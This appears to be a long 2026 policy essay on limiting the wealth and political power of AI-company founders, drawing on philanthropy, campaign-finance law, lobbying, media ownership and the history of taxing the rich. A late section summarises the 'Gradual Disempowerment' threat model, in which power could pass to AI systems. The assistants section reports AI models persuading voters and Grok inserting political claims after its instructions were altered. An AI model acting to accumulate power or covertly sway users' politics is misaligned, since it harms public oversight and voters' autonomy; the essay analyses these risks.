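OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so its charity did not depend on a founder giving anything away. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion of shares in the company and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This made it larger than the Gates Foundation.

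The foundation owned about a quarter of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, but it has much more power than an ordinary shareholder. It can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. These powers give the foundation only limited independence from the company if the same people sit on both boards, as nearly all the foundation's directors did at the time of the restructuring.

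In 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.02 percent of its assets. If it had to pay out 5 percent, it would owe more than $8 billion a year. But the payout and holdings rules cover only private foundations, and it has filed its tax returns as a public charity.

Giving has since increased. The foundation approved $1 billion in grants over about eight months of 2026 and has paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. It has also promised $250 million to help workers and communities adjust to AI, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. Even so, the foundation has affected OpenAI's ownership far more than it has affected potential grant recipients.

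### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company agrees in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. They reasoned that the promise costs little while such profits seem unlikely. Unlike the Anthropic founders' pledge, the contract would be legally binding.

The amount would depend on the company's profits as a share of world economic output. In one illustrative version, the company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. World output is now about $120 trillion a year. A company with annual profits of $500 billion would donate $3.8 billion, and one with profits of $2 trillion would donate about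 $171 billion.

No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI adopted a related arrangement in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved anything above the caps for its nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The nonprofit gave up its claim to nearly all of an extreme windfall, the case the Windfall Clause was meant for.

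The clause would also do little to reduce current AI fortunes because, like an excess profits tax, it would collect nothing from a company that is losing money.

### Speed and the donor's choice

Giving can be much faster than taxation. MacKenzie Scott gave $4.2 billion to 384 organisations in four months of 2020. Union campaigners in California spent about a year on a billionaire tax that voters then rejected. Donors can also support unpopular causes and help people in other countries, whom a national fund would leave out.

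But the donor decides what counts as a good cause. *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours causes such as AI safety and global health. Their money could save many lives in poor countries. It could also make AI safety researchers dependent on people whose companies they are supposed to criticise. Workers who lose their jobs to AI would have no right to any of the money.

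Donors can also change their minds. In June 2026, Buffett broke from his promise to give to the Gates Foundation every year for life, as he distanced himself from Gates during an investigation connected with Jeffrey Epstein (Lake, 2026, *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation*). A charity that had planned around such gifts would have to cut its programmes or find another donor.

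Gates, who plans to give away virtually all his wealth by 2045, thinks governments must act first. In the November interview that Pringle describes, he said that responsibility for inequality "will always rest with governments" and that philanthropy should come from "whatever's left over" after new taxes on billionaires. If a tax took half of a $23 billion stake, a founder who gave away 80 percent of the rest would donate $9.2 billion instead of $18.4 billion, but the government would receive $11.5 billion whether or not the founder kept a promise to donate.

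## Limits on turning money into political power

Laws that limit what money can buy can reduce a founder's power without taking any of the founder's fortune. Campaign finance laws try to do this by capping what candidates spend or what donors give. Taxes are a poor substitute because even a heavy tax can leave a very rich donor with plenty to spend on elections. Elon Musk spent almost half a billion dollars on the 2026 US midterm elections, about 0.05 percent of his fortune. After an 85 percent levy, as heavy as the one on Japan's richest family groups, the same spending would still have been less than 0.4 percent of what he had left.

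### Britain's cap of 1883

Parliamentary candidates in nineteenth-century Britain paid for their own campaigns, and much of the money went on drink, transport, hired helpers and bribes. The Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act of 1883 capped each candidate's spending according to the number of voters, at £620 for an English borough with 10,000. All payments had to go through one agent, who published the accounts. A winner who broke the rules could lose the seat.

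Candidates' declared spending fell from about £1.7 million in 1880 to £1.0 million in 1885, even though Parliament had given many more men the vote. The cost per vote fell by about three-quarters, from nearly 19 shillings to under 5, and was still below 4 in 1910. The spending cap was only part of the cause, because the secret ballot of 1872 and the larger electorate had also made bribery less worthwhile. Parliament did not cap national party spending until 2000, so parties could move their campaigns from the constituencies to national advertising.

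### American law since 1907

In 1907, Congress banned companies from contributing to federal candidates, after an investigation showed that insurance companies had secretly helped finance Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 campaign. No agency enforced the ban, and executives could give their own money and have the company repay them. A 1947 law extended the ban to unions and to independent spending, which is spending on a candidate's behalf without the candidate's cooperation.

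In 1974, after the Watergate scandal, Congress limited gifts to candidates, candidates' use of their own money, their total spending, and independent spending by individuals. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on gifts, because a large gift can buy favours, but struck down the limits on spending. It treated paying for an advertisement as speech, and thought independent spending was less likely to be part of a corrupt bargain. The Court also ruled that the government may not restrict some people's speech to make others' voices relatively stronger. This is a serious obstacle to limiting AI founders' political spending simply because they are so rich.

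*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) began with a nonprofit that wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that companies and unions may spend as much as they like on political advertising that is independent of candidates. Two months later, a federal appeals court allowed unlimited gifts to groups that only spend independently, which became known as super PACs (political action committees).

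| | 1974 law | After *Buckley* | After the 2010 rulings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual's gift to a candidate | $1,000 per election | $1,000 per election | Still limited; $3,500 in 2026 |
| Candidate's total spending | Capped | Unlimited without public funding | Unlimited without public funding |
| Individual's independent spending | $1,000 per candidate | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Company's gift to a candidate | Banned | Banned | Banned |
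| Company's independent spending | Banned | Banned | Unlimited |
| Gifts to independent groups | Limited | Limited | Unlimited |

The rules separating independent from coordinated spending have also loosened. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) let campaigns coordinate with super PACs on door-to-door canvassing, which Musk's America PAC spends heavily on.

### Whether money wins votes, and whether limits help

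*The Price of a Vote* (Bekkouche and Cagé, 2018) estimates that an extra vote in French elections between 1993 and 2014 cost a candidate about €6 in parliamentary races and €32 in municipal ones. France caps a parliamentary candidate's spending at roughly €70,000, so an extra leaflet may reach someone who has heard little from the campaign.

American campaigns spend far more, and each extra dollar seems to do less. In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt compared US House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, to control for differences in their personal appeal. He found that an additional $100,000 gained a candidate less than a third of 1 percent of the vote. Still, removing a limit can change who wins. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) compared states that had banned companies' independent spending before *Citizens United*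 with states that had not, and found that the ruling raised Republicans' chance of winning a state house race by about 4 percentage points.

Brazil provides some of the best evidence on spending caps. In 2015 it capped spending on mayoral elections, in most towns at 70 percent of the highest amount any candidate had spent there in 2012, with a minimum cap of about 100,000 reais. A town where the top spender had used 200,000 reais got a cap of 140,000, while a town where the top spender had used 110,000 got a cap of 100,000, which hardly restricted anyone. The formula changed at about 143,000 reais of past spending, and towns just above and below that point were otherwise similar. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) used this change to isolate the effect of the cap. Stricter caps attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made sitting mayors less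 likely to be reelected.

Brazil's Supreme Court banned corporate donations in the same year. *The Spoils of Victory* (Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson, 2014) had compared public-works companies whose candidates for Congress narrowly won with those whose candidates narrowly lost. It found that when a candidate from the governing Workers' Party won, the donor received extra government contracts worth at least 14 times its donation. The ban's effect is harder to measure because it applied everywhere at once and began in the same elections as the caps. Rich candidates could still fund their own campaigns. João Doria, a businessman, put millions of reais of his own into his successful 2016 campaign for mayor of São Paulo. Congress later replaced much of the companies' money with a public fund that party leaders distribute. The fund reached about 4.9 billion reais in 2022.

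A common objection to spending caps is that they protect incumbents, who are already well known, from challengers who need advertising. In Brazil, the caps hurt incumbents instead. France limits candidates' spending in districts with more than 9,000 inhabitants, and the state repays the expenses of those who win more than 5 percent of the vote. *The Impact of Campaign Finance Rules on Candidate Selection and Electoral Outcomes* (Broberg, Pons and Tricaud, 2022) compares districts just above and below this population. It finds that the rules made departmental elections more competitive and incumbents less likely to win, but had no such effect in municipal elections. Perhaps the cap was not the cause, since the paper attributes the effect to the repayments. Incumbents also write the rules, and could set a cap too low for any challenger to become known.

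Strict spending limits can also silence people who want to spend very little. British law once barred anyone other than a candidate from spending more than £5 to promote or oppose a candidate. The authorities prosecuted Phyllis Bowman, an anti-abortion campaigner, for distributing leaflets about candidates' views in 1992. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the limit violated her freedom of expression.

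### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Musk spent mainly to keep Republican majorities in Congress, not to influence AI policy. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) counts $445.6 million up to 14 October. Another $41 million in the final weeks brings this to the $486 million that Bloomberg calculated, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) puts the total at $515 million and reports that America PAC refunded $20 million after the election.

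More than $200 million went into the Texas Senate race, which the Democrat James Talarico won. Musk backed 106 candidates, and 44 of them lost. "I feel pretty foolish about having spent so much money," he said afterwards. He had gotten much more for his $290 million in 2024, since his candidate became president and put him in charge of cutting federal spending.

Super PACs focused on AI spent far less. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts their total at $72.3 million by 6 November, while a tracker quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) shows $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The table summarises the main groups, using Gage's figures.

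| Group | Main sources of money | Aim | Competitive general-election races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to a linked nonprofit; Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | Binding safety rules for leading AI developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
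| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI companies' money a political liability | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

The two largest networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without electing an opponent of regulation.

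After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Backing safe candidates can win a future legislator's goodwill and make a donor look powerful. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that a high win rate can mislead. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

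These results are weak evidence of how many votes the money moved. Nearly all the candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans, and many Republicans would have lost however much donors spent, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. AI money also seems to have provoked a reaction. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, found advertisements about holding the industry to account in 136 federal and governors' races. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

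Large donors can influence politicians even when their candidates lose. In *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026), a spending expert says that big donors also help set the agenda. Donors get more access to politicians, too. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior staff and members of Congress attended three to four times as often when the group revealed that the people they would be meeting were donors.

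### How limits would act on AI founders

Congress cannot cap independent spending unless the Supreme Court reverses its position or the states ratify a constitutional amendment. In 2024 Maine voters approved a narrower measure, a $5,000 limit on gifts to super PACs, but a federal judge blocked it the next year. A similar nationwide limit would have kept almost all of the Brockmans' $25 million out of Leading the Future, but they could still have bought advertisements themselves, which *Buckley* protects. *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) also lets companies spend without limit on ballot measures such as California's Proposition 40.

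Public funding avoids the constitutional problem because it adds money instead of restricting it. Seattle gives each resident four $25 vouchers to donate to local candidates. Judging by the French study, paying challengers' costs may matter more than capping spending. But no voucher scheme could match a donor who can add $200 million to a single race.

Any limit also gives donors a reason to use less visible channels. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. Donors can also give to causes a politician cares about. Tech Oversight says technology companies paid for most of President Trump's $300 million White House ballroom, a gift that no campaign limit covers.

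### Lobbying

The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, so Congress regulates lobbyists mainly by making them register and by imposing waiting periods on former officials. Former senators must wait two years before they lobby Congress. Such rules exist because lobbyists sell contacts as well as knowledge. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office.

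Waiting periods would work about as well for AI companies as for others, but they usually restrict lobbying, not employment. In November 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, two months after he resigned as army secretary. AI companies also know far more about their unreleased models than officials do, an advantage that waiting periods don't remove. Governments can reduce it by employing their own experts and testing the models themselves.

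### Media and social platforms

The owner of a news outlet can influence elections without campaign spending. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared American towns whose cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with towns without it. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where the channel was available. An effect of that size was enough to matter in the 2000 election, which Florida decided by 537 votes.

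From 1975 to 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission barred companies from acquiring both a newspaper and a broadcasting station in the same city. American regulators have also capped the share of households that one owner's television stations can reach. Broadcasters needed a government licence to use scarce frequencies, which gave the state a legal basis for such limits. A social platform needs no licence, and a cap on its audience would require it to turn users away.

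A ban on owning two kinds of business would apply better to AI fortunes. SpaceX owns both the social platform X and the AI assistant Grok. A rule like the 1975 one could force it to sell one. As with other break-ups, Musk would be no poorer, but he would have fewer ways to reach voters. Courts would still ask whether the government was really trying to control speech.

### AI assistants

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, including questions about politics. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with an AI model that argued for one of the candidates. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than researchers have usually found for campaign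 advertisements. The participants knew they were in a study, and ordinary assistants are not supposed to campaign. But a company can change an assistant's answers for all its users at once. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions.

The nearest historical rules are common-carrier duties, which require a company to serve all customers on reasonable and equal terms. Congress imposed them on railways in 1887 and on telephone companies in 1910. They would suit the sale of access to AI models, where they could, for example, stop a developer from refusing to serve one party's campaign or charging it more than another's. They do not fit the models' answers, because an assistant composes its own words instead of carrying its customers' words as a telephone company does, and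 no regulator could define a neutral answer to every political question.

American broadcasters must offer rival candidates equal opportunities to buy airtime, and a similar rule could apply to political advertisements in AI assistants. For ordinary answers, governments could require companies to publish the instructions they give their assistants and let outsiders test the assistants for political bias. Publishing the instructions would have exposed the change to Grok's, but it would not reveal a bias that came from training.

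### Reliance on a few companies

A government that depends on a company for defence or security work has trouble regulating that company's owner. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Musk said that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. No election law addresses this kind of power, and a tax on Musk's shares would reduce it only if he lost control of SpaceX.

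Defence ministries have long dealt with this problem by buying from more than one supplier. In 1984 the US Air Force was unhappy with Pratt & Whitney, the only maker of engines for its F-16 fighters. It gave General Electric 75 percent of the next year's order and Pratt & Whitney the rest, and the two companies competed for each year's purchases after that. The Air Force had to pay to develop and maintain two engines, but neither company could interrupt its supply of engines.

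The Pentagon has applied the same idea to AI. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Having alternatives helped the Pentagon in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Having several suppliers therefore weakens founders' power over the government, including their power to refuse uses they consider dangerous.

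A government can replace an AI model more easily than a jet engine, unless it has built its systems around one company's product. But AI suppliers rely on the same few chip and cloud companies, so they are less independent than they look. A government could protect itself further by owning some compute and keeping copies of the models it depends on, with a contractual right to run them if a supplier withdrew.

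## Why governments adopted these measures, and whether AI weakens the reasons

Almost every measure described so far required a government to act against rich and influential people. Scholars disagree about why governments did this, but most of their explanations start from something rulers needed from ordinary people: military service, labour, taxes or public order. AI could make several of these less necessary.

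### Soldiers and the "conscription of wealth"

*Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) compares the top income tax rates of 20 countries between 1800 and 2013. It finds that governments raised these rates most steeply during and just after wars for which they mobilised a large part of the population. *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of their later book, gives average top rates around the First World War. Between 1913 and 1920, the rate rose from 4 to 63 percent in countries that mobilised and from 10 to 17 percent in countries that did not. The 63 percent figure may be too high, because the scale on Scheve and Stasavage's own 2015 chart stops at 50 percent, but the gap between the two groups is large either way.

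Over the whole period, they associate a mass war with a top rate 15 to 17 percentage points higher. Giving all men the vote made no clear difference. Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, had found the same pattern for inheritance taxes, which even a weak state can collect. But democracy may have mattered in combination with war. In one of their calculations, war added about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and almost nothing elsewhere. In another, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

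Scheve and Stasavage attribute the effect of war to ideas about fairness. When a government forces poor young men to risk their lives, many people think the rich should give something up too. In April 1917 Canada's finance minister still rejected an income tax. The government announced conscription in May, unions demanded the "conscription of wealth", and an income tax bill followed in July. In the British Parliament, arguments of this kind rose from less than 6 percent of all claims about fair taxation before the war to 62 percent during it.

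To pay for wars, governments raised taxes on everyone, but far more on the rich. Between 1913 and 1918, the total tax burden on a British income of £200 rose from 4 to 8 percent, while the burden on an income of £50,000 rose from 8 to 51 percent.

Hemel doubts that fairness was the main cause. The top American rate stayed above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70 percent just as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam. He suggests that bargaining power may matter more, because armies needed huge numbers of young men and the rich could not supply them. Dorr and Shin add in *War, inequality, and taxation* (2020) that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it. Ukraine is a recent exception to the pattern. It has had more than 2 percent of its population in the armed forces since Russia's invasion in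 2022, but it raised its military tax on incomes in 2024 from 1.5 to 5 percent for rich and poor alike.

If governments adopted these measures mainly because voters thought them fair, a good enough argument might persuade voters to tax AI fortunes in peacetime. But if they were mainly responding to ordinary people's bargaining power, people would now need to have something that governments or AI companies cannot do without.

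### The threat of revolt

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give more weight to the fear of revolution. In their account, crowds can threaten an elite only occasionally, such as during an economic crisis. The elite can promise to share its wealth, but people have little reason to believe it will keep paying once the danger has passed. If a revolt is possible in one year out of five, a promise of £10 a year is worth only about £2 a year to a worker, because the elite can stop paying in the other four. Workers find an offer of the vote more convincing, because they can use it to tax the rich every year.

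Britain extended the vote in 1832 after serious riots, and Sweden's conservatives accepted universal suffrage in late 1918, weeks after revolution broke out in Germany. But the theory explains the spread of voting better than it explains high taxes on the rich. Hemel reports that top rates did not rise significantly in the ten years after countries gave all men the vote. New voters may have cared more about schools and pensions. Scheve and Stasavage did not examine the effect of women's votes, which other researchers have linked to progressive economic policies.

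A looser version of the idea is that extreme inequality leads to measures that reduce it. Gardels, in *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It*, thought that California's billionaire tax had a very good chance of passing, but voters rejected it. Scheve and Stasavage found that high inequality in one period did not predict higher top tax rates in the next, although high tax rates did predict lower inequality later.

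### Workers and taxpayers

Workers can also refuse to work. The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi argued that redistribution depends on how well workers organise in unions and parties. Other scholars emphasise that a government that relies on taxes from millions of wages has a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and employed, and to convince them that the rich are paying tax too.

Neutral Sweden, where the top wealth share also fell, fits Korpi's argument fairly well. The Social Democrats governed almost without interruption from 1932 to 1976, and by the 1980s around 80 percent of employees belonged to a union. But war and revolution affected Sweden too. Its elite conceded wider voting rights in 1918 with the revolution in Germany in mind, and the government called up large numbers of soldiers during the Second World War to protect its neutrality. Across all 20 countries, Scheve and Stasavage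 associate a left-wing head of government with a top tax rate only 2 to 4 percentage points higher, and some of those estimates could be due to chance.

In the 2000s, income inequality fell in most of Latin America without a major war or revolution, which makes the region a clearer example of peaceful change. Brazil's elected governments raised the minimum wage and paid cash to poor families, helped by high prices for the country's exports. These policies helped the poor, but Brazilian tax records suggest that the top 1 percent's share of income hardly changed between 2006 and 2012.

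### How AI could weaken this bargaining power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case that AI could remove these pressures. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. They also influence both without trying, because businesses need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. To function, even brutal governments had to keep enough people alive and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is a large part of why institutions have stayed useful to people, and that nobody has seen what happens without it.

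A strike shows how the change would work. Suppose 1,000 workers walk out of a company that earns $1 million a day. If production stops, the owner loses all of that money. If AI can do nine-tenths of the work, the strike costs the owner only about $100,000 a day. Each striker still loses as much pay as before, so the owner can wait much longer than the workers can.

Armies were becoming less dependent on large numbers of soldiers before modern AI. Scheve and Stasavage attribute the rise of the mass army to railways, which could move and supply millions of men, and its decline to weapons that can strike precisely from a distance. AI-controlled drones could continue this trend, although the war in Ukraine has needed large numbers of both drones and soldiers.

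The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, affects their bargaining power and government revenue. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. Waldenström's figure of about 80 percent is a share of national income, which is smaller than GDP because it excludes wear and tear on buildings and machines. Growiec and colleagues expect the labour share to fall steeply, and cite research finding that AI development has already lowered it in European regions. They think manual workers may keep their jobs for longer if robots are scarce. Most of the income workers lose would go to the already rich, since the top 10 percent of Americans own 93 percent of company shares, according to Gardels.

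European governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. If wages are taxed at 40 percent and capital income at 20 percent, shifting 5 percent of all income from workers to owners reduces tax revenue by 1 percent of all income. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect for the European Union. In its main scenario, the share of tasks done by machines rises by 5 percentage points in private business and 2.5 points in public services. The economy grows by 12 percent, but if public services grow with demand, budget deficits widen by almost 1 percent of output. If governments hold services at their present level, deficits shrink by 1.5 percent of output.

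That pressure is manageable, and wages rise in the scenario. Countries would do worse if foreigners owned the new machines, because much of the income would escape their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a much larger change, in which states get most of their revenue from taxing AI profits and have little reason to keep their citizens represented.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares such states with countries that live on oil. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman are extremely poor. This is wrong for the two Gulf states, which spend heavily on public services, but their citizens have little say in government, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

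Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may be unable to stop this change even if they notice it, because the pressures behind it reinforce one another. Companies that insist on employing people lose business to companies that do not. The winners then have more money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes laws protecting workers less likely. In this account, power could eventually pass to AI systems, so the founders of AI companies might lose it too. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent this.

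### Votes, time and the power to compel

One reply is that people would still have their votes. Retired people cannot strike and rarely fight, yet rich democracies pay them large pensions, partly because so many of them vote. The comparison is imperfect, because workers expect to retire and so have their own reason to support pensions. Historically, votes have also brought benefits for ordinary people much more often than high taxes on the rich.

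The change may also be slow. Growiec and colleagues describe AI's economic effects as disappointing so far outside a few areas, such as coding. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 economists, half expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). A slow change would help if governments used the time to shift taxes from wages to capital and set up other sources of income for workers. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument would still apply, because it is about gradual change.

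States would also keep the power to compel, because a government does not need its citizens' labour to freeze a bank account or seize a data centre. Several oil-exporting states took over foreign companies in the 1970s, although their oil industries employed few people. If wage taxes raised less money, governments would have a new reason to tax AI companies. But Scheve and Stasavage found that the countries most desperate for money were not the ones that taxed the rich, so need alone may not lead to such taxes.

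The power to compel is useful to citizens only if they control the government. At present, a ruler who ignores an election depends on thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers, any of whom can refuse an order. If AI did their jobs, a ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate. Votes matter only as long as someone enforces the result, so this is the most serious weakness in the replies.

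### What Americans wanted in 2026

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 849 American adults about a senator's proposal to make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a publicly owned fund. About seven in ten supported it, 21 percent strongly and 48 percent somewhat. Another 841 people answered the same question with Bernie Sanders named as the senator, and 64 percent supported it. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 59 percent of Republicans supported the proposal without his name and 48 percent with it.

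This support is probably soft. Most supporters backed the idea only "somewhat", the published results show no option for people who were unsure, and nobody had yet spent hundreds of millions of dollars arguing against the idea, as opponents did with Proposition 40. Hemel cites an earlier Gallup poll in which 52 percent of Americans wanted heavy taxes on the rich to reduce inequality. About two years later, in 2017, Congress cut the top income tax rate.

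Economists have called for preparation more than for redistribution. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement in July that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The statement, reproduced in Fortune (2026), calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people, but does not propose a tax or a public stake in AI companies.

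The local votes on data centres in November are stronger evidence of what people will do, because many had direct consequences. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. A Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

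These communities had bargaining power that did not depend on their labour. AI companies need land, electricity and permission to build, and will still need them even if they need fewer workers. But some of the votes were only advisory, and a company that one town turns away can try another. If enough towns refuse, data centres become scarcer, which makes existing ones more valuable and could make their owners richer. Communities that want a share of the wealth would have to bargain for payments instead of banning construction.

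Campaigners in Texas made an argument close to the fairness argument that Scheve and Stasavage consider most effective, that the rich should pay because the state has favoured them. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which may cost around $3.3 billion. A local organiser told Ruddock that rural voters had connected such tax breaks with school closures. Ending a tax break is a much smaller step than taxing fortunes, but campaigners can make this argument without a war.

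### Forty years against four

American governments took decades to respond to the industrial fortunes of the nineteenth century. The table compares the dates of those responses with the first years of the AI boom.

| Event | Date | Time since the first event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Industrial fortunes** | | |
| Founding of Standard Oil | January 1870 | |
| First federal antitrust law | July 1890 | 20 years |
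| Supreme Court order to break up Standard Oil | May 1911 | 41 years |
| Start of the modern federal income tax | 1913 | 43 years |
| Peak top income tax rate, 94 percent | 1944 | 74 years |
| **AI fortunes** | | |
| Release of ChatGPT | November 2022 | |
| SpaceX's listing, which made Musk a trillionaire | June 2026 | 3.5 years |
| Anthropic's listing | November 2026 | 4 years |

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it compares the founding of a company with the release of a product. SpaceX was founded in 2002 and Anthropic in 2021. But Standard Oil dominated American refining by around 1880, and the court order still came three decades later. Such a delay matters more when fortunes grow faster. A fortune that earns 7 percent a year takes 41 years to grow sixteenfold, while one that earns 40 percent takes a little over eight.

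Anton Korinek, one of the organisers of the July statement, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, to electricity and to computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Governments can move quickly when they have to. Congress raised the top income tax rate from 15 percent in 1916 to 77 percent in 1918, and Canada introduced an income tax three months after rejecting one. Sudden mass unemployment caused by AI might also push governments to act quickly. If jobs disappear slowly instead, Congress may never face a crisis that forces it to act, and workers will have less bargaining power each year that it waits.
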